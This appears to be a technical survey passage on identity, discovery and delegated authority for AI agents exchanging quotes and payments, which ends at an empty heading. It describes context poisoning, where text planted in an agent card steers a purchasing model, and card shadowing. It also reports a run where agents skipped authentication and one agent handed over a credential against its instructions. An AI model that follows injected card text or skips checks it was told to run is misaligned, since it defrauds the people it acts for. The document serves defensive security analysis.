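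A digital signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, and two programs can write the same card differently. `{"version": "2.1.0", "name": "Freight Quote Agent"}` has the same content as `{"name":"Freight Quote Agent","version":"2.1.0"}`, but a signature on one would fail on the other. Both sides therefore first convert the card to canonical JSON, a single agreed way of writing it. The freight company's software proceeds as follows:

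1. It removes the `signatures` field, because a signature cannot cover itself, and leaves out certain fields that hold only default values.
2. It writes the rest as canonical JSON, with the field names in a fixed order, no unnecessary spaces and a uniform style for numbers.
3. It writes a header that names the signing algorithm and gives the ID of the key. The header may also give a web address at which clients can find the public key.
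4. It encodes the header and the card as plain characters, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with the private key.
5. It adds the header and signature to the card.

In short:

```text
signature = sign(private key,
                 base64url(header) + "." + base64url(canonical card))
```

Here `base64url` encodes data as plain characters. To check the card, the purchasing agent's software reads the key ID, gets the public key from the address in the header or from its own store of trusted keys, rebuilds the canonical card and tests the signature. Changing one letter of the agent's address in the card makes the check fail. An unaltered card can also fail if the two companies' software treats default values differently.

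A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the keyholder signed it, but not who the keyholder is. The specification describes signatures as a way to verify that a card comes from "the claimed provider", but this works only if the client has independent grounds to believe the key belongs to that provider. A fraudster can create a key pair, put the public key on his own website, copy the freight company's name into a card and sign it. If the purchasing agent accepts whatever key address the card supplies, the fake card will pass the signature check.

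Even if the key does belong to the freight company, the client still doesn't know whether the company delivers on time or pays its debts. According to Ghumare, a client has to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

A signature can also remain valid after the facts on the card have changed. A2A doesn't require a date or an expiry time in the signature's header. An attacker could therefore present a company's genuine card from last year, perhaps with an address the company has since given up, and it would pass the signature check until the company withdrew the key. A client that stores the latest version number it has seen could detect that the card is out of date.

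Many clients may never check a card's signature, because signing is optional and checking is only recommended. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, describes signing and checking as separate features that developers have to switch on. Software between the agent and the client may also remove the signature. The trimmed card in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* has fields for the name, description, interfaces, version and skills, but none for signatures. A program that receives only this version cannot check the original signature, so it depends on Google's software having checked it earlier.

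### Copied cards and hostile text

Ghumare describes two attacks on cards, both identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, called shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. A purchasing agent that finds the copy in a poorly vetted catalogue sees the right name, skills and logo, and sends its order to the attacker. The attacker could even pass the order on to the real freight company and return a real quote, but put his own bank account on the invoice.

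Whether a signature stops this depends on how strict the client is:

| Card that reaches the purchasing agent | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| Copy with a new address and the old signature | Fails |
| Copy with a new address and no signature | No check possible; the client must refuse unsigned cards |
| Copy with a new address, signed with the attacker's key | Passes if the client accepts the attacker's key; fails against a stored key for the freight company |
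| Genuine but outdated card | Passes until the company withdraws the key |
| Dishonest company's own card | Passes |

Fetching the card directly from the freight company's domain over HTTPS also protects against a simple copy of it, because the attacker doesn't control that site. This works only if the purchasing agent has the right domain, since a convincing misspelling would lead it to a different site with a valid HTTPS connection.

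The second attack, context poisoning, is tool poisoning applied to agent cards. The attacker writes instructions for the client's model into a description or an example request. A card could describe a freight service and then add that models comparing carriers must pick this one for all food imports. The purchasing agent reads several cards to choose between them, so that text could influence it even if it never hires the attacker. A signature would offer no protection, because the attacker would sign the hostile text himself.

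Shaikh and Montaruli measured success rates for tool descriptions, and the rates for agent cards could be quite different. Developers can at least limit how much of the card the model reads by having ordinary code handle the address, login details and signature, leaving only short descriptions of skills for the model. Scanning the public card won't catch everything, because an agent can give clients a longer card after they log in.

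### Known addresses, catalogues and registries

So far the purchasing agent has known which company to ask. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. It separates discovery before a task, for instance through a settings file or a fixed web address, from discovery during a task, when an agent searches for something it turns out to need. The fixed address for agent cards works well for the first kind, but a bakery that has never heard of the freight company can't use it to find that company.

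A2A suggests curated catalogues for finding agents. An employer might list twenty approved agents, or a marketplace might list thousands. The protocol does not specify how to search a catalogue or who may be listed. In 2025, A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* listed a standard registry interface as possible future work, and Ghumare reported in September 2026 that there still wasn't one. A purchasing agent that searches three catalogues may therefore need three connectors, which is the problem shared protocols were meant to solve.

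Several projects are trying to fill this gap. AGNTCY, an agent infrastructure project at the Linux Foundation, offers a directory that organisations can run on their own servers, and is inviting them to join a testbed for linking these directories. DNS-AID, another Linux Foundation project, publishes agents' addresses through the domain name system. ANS, the naming service that ties agents to web domains, is meant to add a check on the agent's identity.

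NANDA, a research project that began at the MIT Media Lab, proposes a small central index of agents. For each agent, the index would hold little more than a name and signed pointers to a longer record elsewhere, so an operator could update that record without changing the index. The project has released software for experimenting with parts of this design, but a worldwide index remains a proposal.

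### What the Agent Name Service checks

The fullest account of ANS is an Internet-Draft of April 2026 by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*. Under their design, the freight company would register its agent like this:

1. The company sends a registration authority its domain, the agent's version number and address, and a request for a certificate.
2. The authority checks that the company controls the domain, by asking it to publish a given value on its website or in its domain records.
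3. The company gets two certificates. One is an ordinary web certificate for the domain, and the other is for a name that includes the version, such as `ans://v2.1.0.agent.freight.example`.
4. The authority records the registration in a public log. Anyone can verify that an entry is in the log and that nobody has rewritten earlier ones.
5. Separate discovery services read the registrations and build searchable indexes.

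A client can then choose how much to check. Bronze, the lowest level, relies on certificates. Silver also compares them with the domain's records, and Gold adds a check of the public log.

The draft begins with a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain similar to the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. Basic ANS registration would not stop the attacker, because it requires only control of a domain. Some optional measures might expose the attacker, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), which is an international ID number for companies, or a certificate that verifies the organisation. The payer would have to insist on one of these and know what number or name to expect.

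Courtney and colleagues also raise the problem of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS requires a new registration for every change to the software, but it relies on the operator to submit one. A monitoring service compares the agent's domain records and published card with the log. If the freight company changed its model but not its records or card, the comparison would not detect the change. The log proves only which version the company declared and when.

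Courtney and colleagues acknowledge most of this, saying that registration establishes only who an agent is and leaving audits and reputation to other services. The publicity makes broader claims. The Linux Foundation (2026) says users can verify whether an agent's code has remained unchanged. TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* quotes GoDaddy's claim that its "ANS-verified" badge helps users tell vetted agents from potentially malicious ones. MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS* says MuleSoft's software platform uses an identity based on domain ownership to indicate whether an agent is "trusted and verified". If these labels rest on a domain check alone, a fraudster with a cheap domain could get them too.

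Parts of ANS are running. GoDaddy (2025) announced on 20 November 2025 that it had opened its ANS interface to developers, and GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* presents a public registry where operators can list their agents. The open standard is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation announced only an intent to launch it, though It's FOSS describes the project as now part of the foundation. The draft provides for many competing registration authorities, but the first phase of its software kit has only one.

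### Who decides which agents are visible

A registry that lists freight agents has to decide how to rank them. GoDaddy's *List registered agents*, the documentation for its search interface, describes a search that returns a ranked list with 20 agents to a page, or up to 100 if the caller asks. The results include a trust score, and GoDaddy supplies the default scoring profile. Callers can change the weights for identity and integrity or set minimum scores. Agents whose registrations the registry has revoked don't appear unless the caller asks for them.

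Each of these defaults is reasonable, but together they give the registry a lot of influence over who gets work. Most developers will probably leave them alone. A purchasing agent that requests quotes from the first three results will never consider the company in 21st place, however good its price. Under the ANS draft, a company can raise its identity score with a more demanding certificate or an LEI. If GoDaddy scores agents the same way, a small freight company without this paperwork will rank lower for reasons that have little to do with how well it moves freight. GoDaddy also sells domains and certificates, so it has a commercial interest in what counts towards a score.

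Removal is an even stronger power. A registry needs it for cases such as hiding an agent whose domain has passed to a new owner. But if the registry removed the freight company by mistake, the company would vanish from ordinary searches, and the purchasing agent couldn't tell from the results that it was missing. The registry may also learn who is looking for what. A record of the bakery's searches for vanilla importers could be valuable to its suppliers.

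The ANS design limits this power by separating registration from search. Anyone may read the public events and build a rival index with different rankings. This is a real safeguard, but most people use only a few search engines even though anyone may index the web. It also doesn't help a company whose registration the registration authority has refused or revoked, because every index draws on the same records. Courtney and colleagues describe the authority and the log as the system's two "chokepoints".

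### Agents that negotiate their own format

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project from 2024, leaves more for the agents to work out between themselves. Each agent identifies itself with a DID rather than an account at the other company. ANP's own type of DID stores the agent's public keys in a file on a web domain, so ANP, like A2A and ANS, still depends on the domain name system for names.

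The larger difference is how the agents agree on a message format. A2A fixes the outer structure (tasks, messages and artifacts) and lets the agents put almost anything inside. ANP lets them negotiate the format first. The purchasing agent describes in ordinary language what it wants to exchange and proposes a format. The freight agent accepts it or suggests changes, such as adding a field for the temperature the vanilla must be kept at during shipping. Each agent then loads or generates code to handle the agreed format, and the two can test it before they exchange real data. They can reuse the format later without negotiating again.

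This could help two agents whose developers never planned for them to work together, and the resulting messages can be more precise than prose. It also adds delay and new ways to fail. A model may write ANP's code minutes before the deal, leaving little time for the thorough testing a developer can give an A2A connector before release. A dishonest partner can influence what that code does, so the bakery would want to give it very limited access to its other systems.

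IBM merged the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) into A2A, as Ghumare notes. Two unrelated protocols share the abbreviation. The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets agents buy from online shops.

### Skills and payment

A2A also doesn't define what a skill means. A card lists each skill's name, description and tags, with optional example requests, but no shared dictionary defines what `import-quote` includes. One freight agent might quote €600 with insurance and customs paperwork, while another with the same tags quotes €540 for transport alone and later charges €150 for the rest. Ghumare says that a model or the developer's own rules must therefore still match tasks to agents. A language model can often spot such a difference, but only if it appears in the card or the quote.

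Payment is outside the protocol too. A2A has no standard object for an invoice, a deposit or a signed contract, and a completed task does not by itself commit the bakery to anything. Companies can add these through extensions if both agents support them. Google Cloud and PayPal are working on payment authorisation as a separate layer that runs alongside A2A. Without that or something similar, the purchasing agent can get a €600 quote over A2A but has to pay some other way.

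## How an agent proves its identity

The purchasing agent now has a €600 quote and an agent card with a valid signature, but anyone can create a key and sign a card. Before paying, the bakery needs evidence that the key used to sign this card belongs to a licensed carrier. The freight agent could supply that evidence with a decentralized identifier (DID) and a verifiable credential. A DID is a name that its holder controls with a private key. A verifiable credential is a statement that an issuer signs and that others can check without relying on the subject's word.

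### Checking a carrier licence

Suppose a national transport authority issues carrier licences as verifiable credentials. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, describe how an AI agent would obtain and present such a credential under the standards of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). For the freight agent, the preparation takes three steps:

1. The freight company's software generates a key pair and keeps the private key secret. Nothing connects the key to the company yet.
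2. The company chooses a DID, here `did:web:agent.freight.example`, and publishes a DID document that lists the public key. This connects the key to the name.
3. The company asks the authority for a credential and signs the request with the private key. The authority checks the signature, finds the company in its register of carriers and signs a credential for that DID. This connects the name to the licence.

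The DID document, slightly shortened, might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "did:web:agent.freight.example",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "did:web:agent.freight.example#key-1",
    "type": "Ed25519VerificationKey2020",
    "controller": "did:web:agent.freight.example",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mkw..."
  }],
  "authentication": ["did:web:agent.freight.example#key-1"]
}
```

The `authentication` field states which key the agent may use to prove that it controls the DID. The credential is a separate file, which the freight company stores itself:

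```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "CarrierLicence"],
  "issuer": "did:web:transport-authority.example",
  "validUntil": "2027-06-30T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:web:agent.freight.example",
    "operator": "Example Freight Ltd",
    "licenceNumber": "CL-4471"
  },
  "proof": { "proofValue": "z3FXQ..." }
}
```

When the two agents meet, the purchasing agent's software sends a nonce, a random value that it has never used before. The freight agent's software puts the nonce and the credential into one message, called a verifiable presentation, and signs it with the private key. The purchasing agent's software then resolves the DID, meaning that it fetches the DID document, and makes the following checks:

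| Check | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| The key in the DID document fits the signature on the presentation | Someone with the private key signed the presentation |
| The presentation contains the right nonce | They signed it after the challenge, so it isn't an old recording |
| The authority's key fits the signature on the credential | The authority signed exactly these claims |
| The authority is on the bakery's list of trusted issuers | The bakery has a reason to believe this issuer about licences |
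| The credential names the same DID as the presentation | The sender isn't using another agent's licence |
| The credential has not expired, and the authority has not revoked it | The licence is still in force |

The nonce is necessary because a credential isn't secret. Every customer who has checked the freight agent's licence has a copy of it, but none of them can sign a new nonce with the freight agent's key.

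However, a nonce alone doesn't stop a relay. A fraudster could pose as the freight company to the bakery and as a customer to the freight company, pass the bakery's nonce to the real freight agent, and send its signed answer back to the bakery. *DID-Based Service Discovery, Authentication, and Authorization Framework for MCP Agents* (Xu, 2026), an Internet-Draft from China Mobile unrelated to AgentDID, puts the challenger's DID in the challenge with the nonce, and the other side signs both. If the freight agent's answer names the fraudster as the challenger, the bakery's software can reject it.

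The list of trusted issuers matters most, and cryptography can't help the bakery write it. A fraudster can set up a "Transport Authority" with its own DID and issue himself a cryptographically valid licence. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) leaves open who should designate trustworthy issuers and under what law. It suggests adapting the EU's eIDAS regulation, which already provides for official lists of trusted issuers for people and companies.

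### Where the public key is

DIDs come in many types, called methods, which differ mainly in where a verifier finds the public key and who can replace it.

| Method | Location of the key | Who can replace it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `did:key` | In the name itself | Nobody | No updates or revocation, so a stolen key ruins the name |
| `did:web` | In a file on a website | Whoever controls the domain or the web server | Depends on domain names and web certificates |
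| Ledger-based | In a record on a shared ledger, such as a blockchain | Whoever holds the authorised key | Adds fees, delays and dependence on the ledger |

AgentDID uses the Ethereum blockchain and gives each agent two key pairs. The agent signs presentations with an operational key, while its controller keeps an administrative key that can replace the operational one. An attacker who breaks into the running agent can therefore sign as the agent until the controller replaces that key, but can't take over the agent's identifier.

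Like an ANS name, a `did:web` identifier is controlled by whoever controls the domain. If the freight company let `freight.example` lapse, a new owner could put their own public key in the DID document and present an old copy of the carrier licence. The presentation would pass every signature check, because the authority did issue that licence to that DID. The bakery would have to rely on the authority revoking the licence or on the licence expiring.

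### Certificates, company logins and workload identities

The bakery could do much of this without a DID. An ordinary web certificate shows that the purchasing agent has reached the holder of `freight.example`. If the transport authority runs an online register that lists each carrier's domain, the purchasing agent can look up the licence there. This takes two familiar lookups, and the licence information is up to date. It works badly if the register doesn't list domains, or if the bakery deals with carriers from thirty countries whose registers all work differently. In that case, a common credential format would save a lot of custom code.

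**Company identity providers** are the usual choice for agents inside one firm. The provider logs the agent in and issues tokens that the firm's other services accept, and an administrator can suspend the agent everywhere at once. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that such systems create a single point of failure and stop at the company's boundary. The boundary is a problem for the bakery, because the freight company has no reason to accept tokens from the bakery's provider until the two firms agree to it. Inside the freight company, though, central control is mostly an advantage.

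**Workload identities** identify a running program. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes SPIFFE as the most mature option and reports that the payments company Block already uses this standard in production for its agents. SPIFFE's reference software issues a short-lived certificate only after checking properties of the process requesting it, such as its user account, the software image it started from and the cloud machine it runs on. Another process on the same machine therefore cannot simply request the freight agent's certificate. But the freight company runs this system itself, so the certificate shows the bakery only what the company claims about its own computers.

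Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. If five agents share a key, the service they call can't identify which of them placed an order.

The case for DIDs is strongest when companies making a deal share no identity provider and don't want to appoint one. The freight company can take its name and licence to a new cloud host without asking every customer to register it again. It can replace its keys without asking a certificate authority, and the bakery can check the signature on the licence without an account at the authority that issued it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that central registration assumes a trusted registrar and one lasting address, whereas operators can copy and retire agents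 at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust each other. The paper concludes that only self-certifying DIDs can give such agents unique names.

That conclusion goes too far, because a workload identity system can also issue certificates at machine speed within one company. The point about mutual distrust is stronger, but it applies best to agents with no lasting operator. The freight company has an address, a tax number and a licence, and the bakery would claim against the company for lost vanilla, however many copies of its agent are started or shut down.

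Otsuka and colleagues point out that DID systems still need authorities to run the registries of methods, the rules on trusted issuers and the revocation lists. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' prototype retrieved its keys from a test ledger operated by the Province of British Columbia, so the two companies in the experiment had in effect agreed to rely on the province.

A DID therefore seems worthwhile when an agent has to carry credentials from several issuers to many partners, or change providers without changing its name. It adds mostly complexity when all the agents belong to one company, or when two companies already have accounts with each other. A `did:web` that an agent uses only to log in, with no credentials, depends on a domain and its certificates, as an ordinary website does.

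### What the key identifies

All these methods ultimately check a key, and the key stays the same when most of what the bakery cares about changes. Suppose the transport authority inspects the freight agent on Monday. On Tuesday the company switches to a cheaper model, adds an instruction to recommend the most expensive route and connects a tool that shares customers' budgets with an advertiser. On Wednesday the agent presents its licence, signs the nonce and still passes every check.

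The word "identity" covers at least four things here, and each needs different evidence:

| Identity | In the vanilla deal | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The company that runs the freight agent | Domain, company number, licence |
| Software | Its model, instructions, tools and code | Fingerprint of the files, audit, hardware attestation |
| Running instance | The one process that prepared this quote | Workload certificate |
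| Principal | The company or person for whom it acts | Signed grant of authority |

The operator and the principal are often different. The bakery probably rents its purchasing agent from a software company, so the software company is the operator and the bakery's owner is the principal. A key that identifies the software company doesn't show that the owner agreed to buy anything.

Otsuka and colleagues also distinguish the trained model from the configured agent, because two companies can run the same model with opposite instructions. An agent's description of its model is very weak evidence of which model it runs. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) defines a field in which an agent can state its type, such as "claude" or "gpt", but forbids using that field for security decisions.

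A thief with a copy of the key can also sign as the company. Special hardware prevents copying by signing without releasing the key, but an intruder who can send requests to the hardware can still get signatures.

Companies also have good reasons to copy their agents. Before Christmas, the freight company might run 300 instances of its agent, all with one key. If one of them books the wrong ship, the signature shows that the company's agent did it but not which instance. A separate key for each instance would make the fault easier to trace, but a separate carrier licence for each of 300 short-lived programs would make little sense. The company could instead keep one lasting DID for the agent and give each instance a workload certificate. Ramil and colleagues likewise see SPIFFE as a possible layer beneath their own scheme. Neither the DID nor the certificates would show how many independent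 parties control a group of agents, which matters for Sybil attacks.

### Testing the model and tools an agent claims to have

Xu and colleagues try to connect the key to the software by having the issuer test the agent before signing its credential. In their proposal, the issuer checks the model by sending a new prompt and looking for the claimed model's watermark in the reply. This watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the developer builds into the model's text, and anyone can detect it with public information. The issuer also sends a test query to each tool the agent claims to have, runs standard benchmarks, and records the benchmarks' names, versions and scores in the credential.

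A credential can't show whether the agent is working now, so the verifier runs two more tests when the agents meet. In the readiness probe, the freight agent must summarise a text, look up the date with one tool and compute a fingerprint of the text with another, all before a deadline. In the context check, each agent computes a fingerprint of their conversation so far. If the fingerprints differ, one side has lost or changed part of the record.

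Registering a DID took 15.4 seconds and used 58,238 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of the computing work that users pay for. That much gas cost about $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. The checks between two agents took about 13.5 seconds in total, which hardly matters for a shipment that takes weeks. Roughly half of that time went to identity and most of the rest to the probe. The total stayed stable as the number of pairs authenticating at once rose from 1 to 50.

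Xu and colleagues measured cost and delay, but not how often the tests detect false claims. Their security proof doesn't show this either, because it defines readiness as behaviour that the verifier can observe. A freight agent that secretly gets another system to answer the probe would count as ready. An agent could also cheat the watermark test by forwarding the issuer's prompt to the model it claims to use while giving its customers a cheaper one, or by switching models after it receives the credential. The watermark test also works only for models whose developers add such a watermark.

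### Proving which code ran

Lin and colleagues make the program itself part of the identity. Their system, Binding Agent ID, forms an agent's identifier from a fingerprint of its program, a fingerprint of its configuration, its owner's identifier and a name. The agent must then prove that it is running that program, using a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a program and produces a proof that anyone can check without seeing the private data. For a program *P* with output *y*, the proof shows that:

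```text
P(public inputs, private inputs) = y
and fingerprint(P) = the registered fingerprint
```

If the freight company changes one line of the program, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proof fails, even if the company still has the right key. The proof would also fail for a thief who copied the key but ran different code.

The proof first compares the operator's face with a stored template, then compares the agent's configuration with a fingerprint on the blockchain, and finally covers each step of the agent's work. Each new proof checks the one before it, so the freight agent can't skip or reorder steps.

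Lin and colleagues tested this on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory. The program's work took less than 20 milliseconds per step, but each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to produce. Proving the start-up checks and three steps of work took about 160 seconds in total. Checking a proof took less than 0.1 seconds. Registering an owner and an agent used about 898,000 units of gas, or nearly $14 at the prices Xu and colleagues used.

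The proof also grew by about 250 KB with each step and reached 1,236 KB after three steps. This conflicts with the paper's theoretical section, which gives a constant size of 150 to 250 KB. At the measured rate, a twenty-step negotiation would produce a proof of more than 5 MB.

This overhead might be acceptable for a large payment, but the proof doesn't cover the language model, which makes most of the agent's decisions. In this design, the model runs on a remote provider's servers. The agent proves that an answer came from, say, OpenAI's server and that nobody altered it on the way, but not how the provider produced it. The provider could therefore change the model without affecting the agent's identifier.

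The face check's proof covers only the comparison between two sets of numbers, and the agent's computer supplies both. Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker may control that computer. Based on their description, such an attacker could probably submit the stored template as if it had just come from the camera. The face check could keep a stranger from starting the agent, but it can't stop a prompt injection in a supplier's quote, even though they claim it prevents command injection.

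The bakery also can't tell what the fingerprint of the freight agent's program stands for unless someone trustworthy has examined that program and published the result. Every bug fix changes the fingerprint and, strictly, requires a new examination.

An agent can also prove its identity using a processor with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that can sign a statement about which code it has loaded. Otsuka and colleagues note that tying a credential to a particular protected area makes an agent harder to clone, but that the hardware will still run an agent whose model has just followed an injected instruction. Ramil and colleagues avoid special hardware and propose comparing an agent's behaviour over time with the model it has registered, so that a secret swap of the model shows up as a change in behaviour. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't compute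 a fingerprint of the model, because it doesn't have the files.

### When the language model runs the checks

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues tried leaving the checks to the language model instead of programming them into the agent. Their 2025 prototype had two companies with two agents each, and every agent had a DID on the ledger and a wallet of credentials. One agent in each company issued credentials to the company's other agent, and agents from different companies then identified themselves to each other over A2A. Ordinary tools computed and checked the signatures, but the model decided which step came next, following a procedure in its written instructions.

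The researchers ran each company's internal procedure 100 times per model and the exchange between companies 10 times per model, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller version of each. GPT-4.1 succeeded nearly every time in one company's procedure and in the exchange, but had a low success rate in the other company's procedure. The two companies' instructions were almost identical, but they used different agent frameworks, which gave the models access to the signing tools in different ways.

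Most failures were simple mistakes. Agents forgot data they had already received, or waited indefinitely for a message that wasn't coming. Sometimes the model left out a field or misspelled an attribute when passing on a credential, which then failed the signature check. These errors would cost the freight company business, but they wouldn't let in an impostor.

In one worse run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough. The issuing agent then handed over a credential, against its written instructions. This happened once in more than 800 runs with models that are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But nobody in the experiment was trying to talk the agents out of the check, as a fraudster would.

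Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move the routing of credentials into ordinary code and leave the model to decide when to share them and how to interpret claims written in prose. This seems clearly right for the signature, the nonce and the list of issuers, because persuasive text can't change the result when a program compares two numbers. It should also save time, since looking up DIDs and running the tools took less than 1% of each run and the models took most of the rest. AgentDID already checks signatures with ordinary code, but it lets a language model judge the answer to the readiness probe, so a dishonest agent could include instructions to the judge in its answer.

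### Finished standards and individual proposals

W3C has published the basic formats as full standards, which it calls Recommendations. DIDs became one in 2022, and version 2.0 of verifiable credentials followed in 2025. Neither standard specifies how an AI agent should use it, and several groups are competing to define that.

| Proposal | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| KYA-OS, formerly MCP-I | DIDs and credentials for agents that use MCP | Specification donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026 |
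| AIMS | Workload identities combined with OAuth | Individual Internet-Draft, submitted to an IETF working group |
| OpenA2A AIP | DIDs, signed challenges and a trust score | Individual Internet-Draft, first version, July 2026 |
| Xu's framework for MCP | DIDs, discovery and signed challenges | Individual Internet-Draft, first version, August 2026 |

KYA-OS is ahead of the others in having an organisation to maintain it, but a donation doesn't show that anyone uses the result.

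None of the three Internet-Drafts is a standard, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it. Fane marks OpenA2A AIP as intended for the standards track, which is Fane's aim, not an IETF decision. The name is also unsettled, because other drafts use the abbreviation AIP.

The texts have gaps, as expected at this stage. In the version of AIMS that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed in April 2026, the security considerations section contained only the note "TODO Security". OpenA2A AIP shortens an agent's identifier to eight characters of its key's fingerprint. That allows about 4.3 billion values, so among some 77,000 agents there is an even chance that two share an identifier. A verifier who follows the draft also compares the full public key with the registered one, which should keep one agent from passing as the other.

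Xu's framework leaves the exact bytes that an agent must sign to a later document, so two developers who follow it today could produce signatures that fail each other's checks. Its login also relies on MCP's opening handshake, which the protocol's July 2026 revision removed about two weeks before the draft appeared. For now, a bakery and a freight company that want to use DIDs can use the W3C formats unchanged, but they have to agree privately on the challenge, the trusted issuers and the wording of a carrier licence.

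## How authority passes from a person to an agent and onward

Suppose every identity check has passed. The freight agent belongs to a licensed carrier, and the purchasing agent comes from a software company where the bakery's owner has an account. The freight company still doesn't know whether the owner agreed to spend €600, and the customs service doesn't know whether she wants a carrier to read her records.

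*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. In one of its examples, a diagnostic agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the doctor's full access, including to a video it cannot process because it handles only text. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat about missing information. The login was genuine, but it didn't show that an agent was using it or what that agent could do.

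### From €2,000 to one customs record

Suppose the freight company wants half of its €600 fee as a deposit. The purchasing agent has authority to spend €2,000, but it only needs to pass on authority to spend €300. The freight agent needs no spending authority to check the shipment's customs record.

| Grant | Permitted actions | Amount | Ends | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner to purchasing agent | Pay for and import one shipment of vanilla; read its customs record | €2,000 | 31 December | Payment provider, freight company, customs service |
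| Purchasing agent to freight agent | Collect the freight deposit; read the customs record | €300 | 14 December | Payment provider, customs service |
| Freight agent's customs query | Read the customs record | €0 | After one hour | Customs service |

Each new grant must stay within the one before it:

```text
actions(new)  ⊆ actions(old)
amount(new)   ≤ amount(old)
end(new)      ≤ end(old)
audience(new) ⊆ audience(old)
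```

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the new set is also in the old one. The audience is the set of services that may accept the grant. An agent can't pass on authority it never had, so the freight agent can later read the customs record only if the owner's first grant included it.

Spending limits also have to be checked against the combined total. The purchasing agent could authorise €1,500 for freight and another €1,500 for insurance. Each grant is below the €2,000 limit, but together they come to €3,000. Somebody, probably the payment provider, has to keep a running total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and past actions so that it can reject forbidden combinations.

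### Tokens from an authorisation server

One way to apply these rules is through an authorisation server, a service that decides who gets which access tokens. Under OAuth, the owner logs in through her browser, sees the access the purchasing agent has requested and approves it. The server then issues the agent a token, so the agent never handles her password.

The purchasing agent could forward that token to the freight agent, but then the freight agent could spend €2,000. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the June version of the AIMS draft, warns against tools forwarding the tokens they receive, because this makes the tokens easier to steal and misuse. It recommends token exchange, in which software hands its token to an authorisation server and gets back a new one for a particular service.

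The new token can name the people and agents involved in two ways, which Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, calls impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the token names only the owner, so the customs service's log would show that she read the record herself. With delegation, it names both her and the agent. After the freight agent's exchange, a delegation token for the customs service might contain:

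```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.customs.example",
  "sub": "owner@bakery.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.freight.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://agent.purchasing.example" }
  },
  "aud": "https://customs.example/mcp",
  "exp": 1795176000,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "customs_record",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "MG-2026-8841"
  }]
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, and `sub` is the principal. The outer `act` identifies the agent that is acting now, and the inner `act` identifies the agent that delegated the task to it. The token only allows reading one record at the address in `aud`, and it expires at the time in `exp`.

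The customs service's authorisation server issued this token, but the owner gave her approval elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues describe how to connect the two. The freight agent presents its existing token to the first authorisation server and gets a signed grant addressed to the customs server. It then exchanges that grant there for a customs token. This works only if the customs server already trusts the first server. Two departments of one company usually share a login provider, but a customs service has little reason to trust a bakery's provider.

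Many companies probably skip all this. According to Trent, the user's identity usually disappears when a task passes from one agent to another and then to an MCP server. The gateway calls the server with its own account, which may have access to every customer's data, and the log records only the gateway. Trent writes on a personal blog and gives no figures, but this set-up is easier to build.

Tokens can also leak inside a single company. The freight company's booking software might pass a token to its billing software, which writes it to a log. A thief who finds the token there could use it for a different payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the original token for a transaction token, which is tied to details such as the amount and is useless for any other transaction.

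### Chains of signed credentials

The agents could instead carry the owner's permission with them as signed documents. The owner's software signs a credential that names the purchasing agent's public key and sets the €2,000 limit. The purchasing agent signs a second credential, which names the freight agent's key and sets the €300 limit, and attaches the first. To collect the deposit, the freight agent presents both to the payment provider, whose software then:

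1. checks the signature on the first credential with the owner's public key, which it already has;
2. checks the signature on the second with the key named in the first;
3. confirms that the second grant stays within the first;
4. asks the freight agent to sign a nonce with the key named in the second;
5. checks that neither credential has expired and that nobody has revoked either of them.

Step 3 is necessary because the purchasing agent can sign anything, including a credential for €5,000, and the signature would be valid. The survey notes that cryptography can keep later grants from expanding, but the choice of scope may depend on a model. If a model gave the purchasing agent €20,000 by mistake, every later check would enforce the wrong limit.

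South and colleagues combine signed credentials with a central login service that uses OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The agent's owner logs in to an OpenID provider, registers the agent and signs a delegation token. This token refers to two others, one describing the owner and one describing the agent. A service that trusts the provider can check that all three belong together. The delegation token can also include the agent's goal, its limits and an address where services can report the agent's actions.

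### Comparing tokens with credential chains

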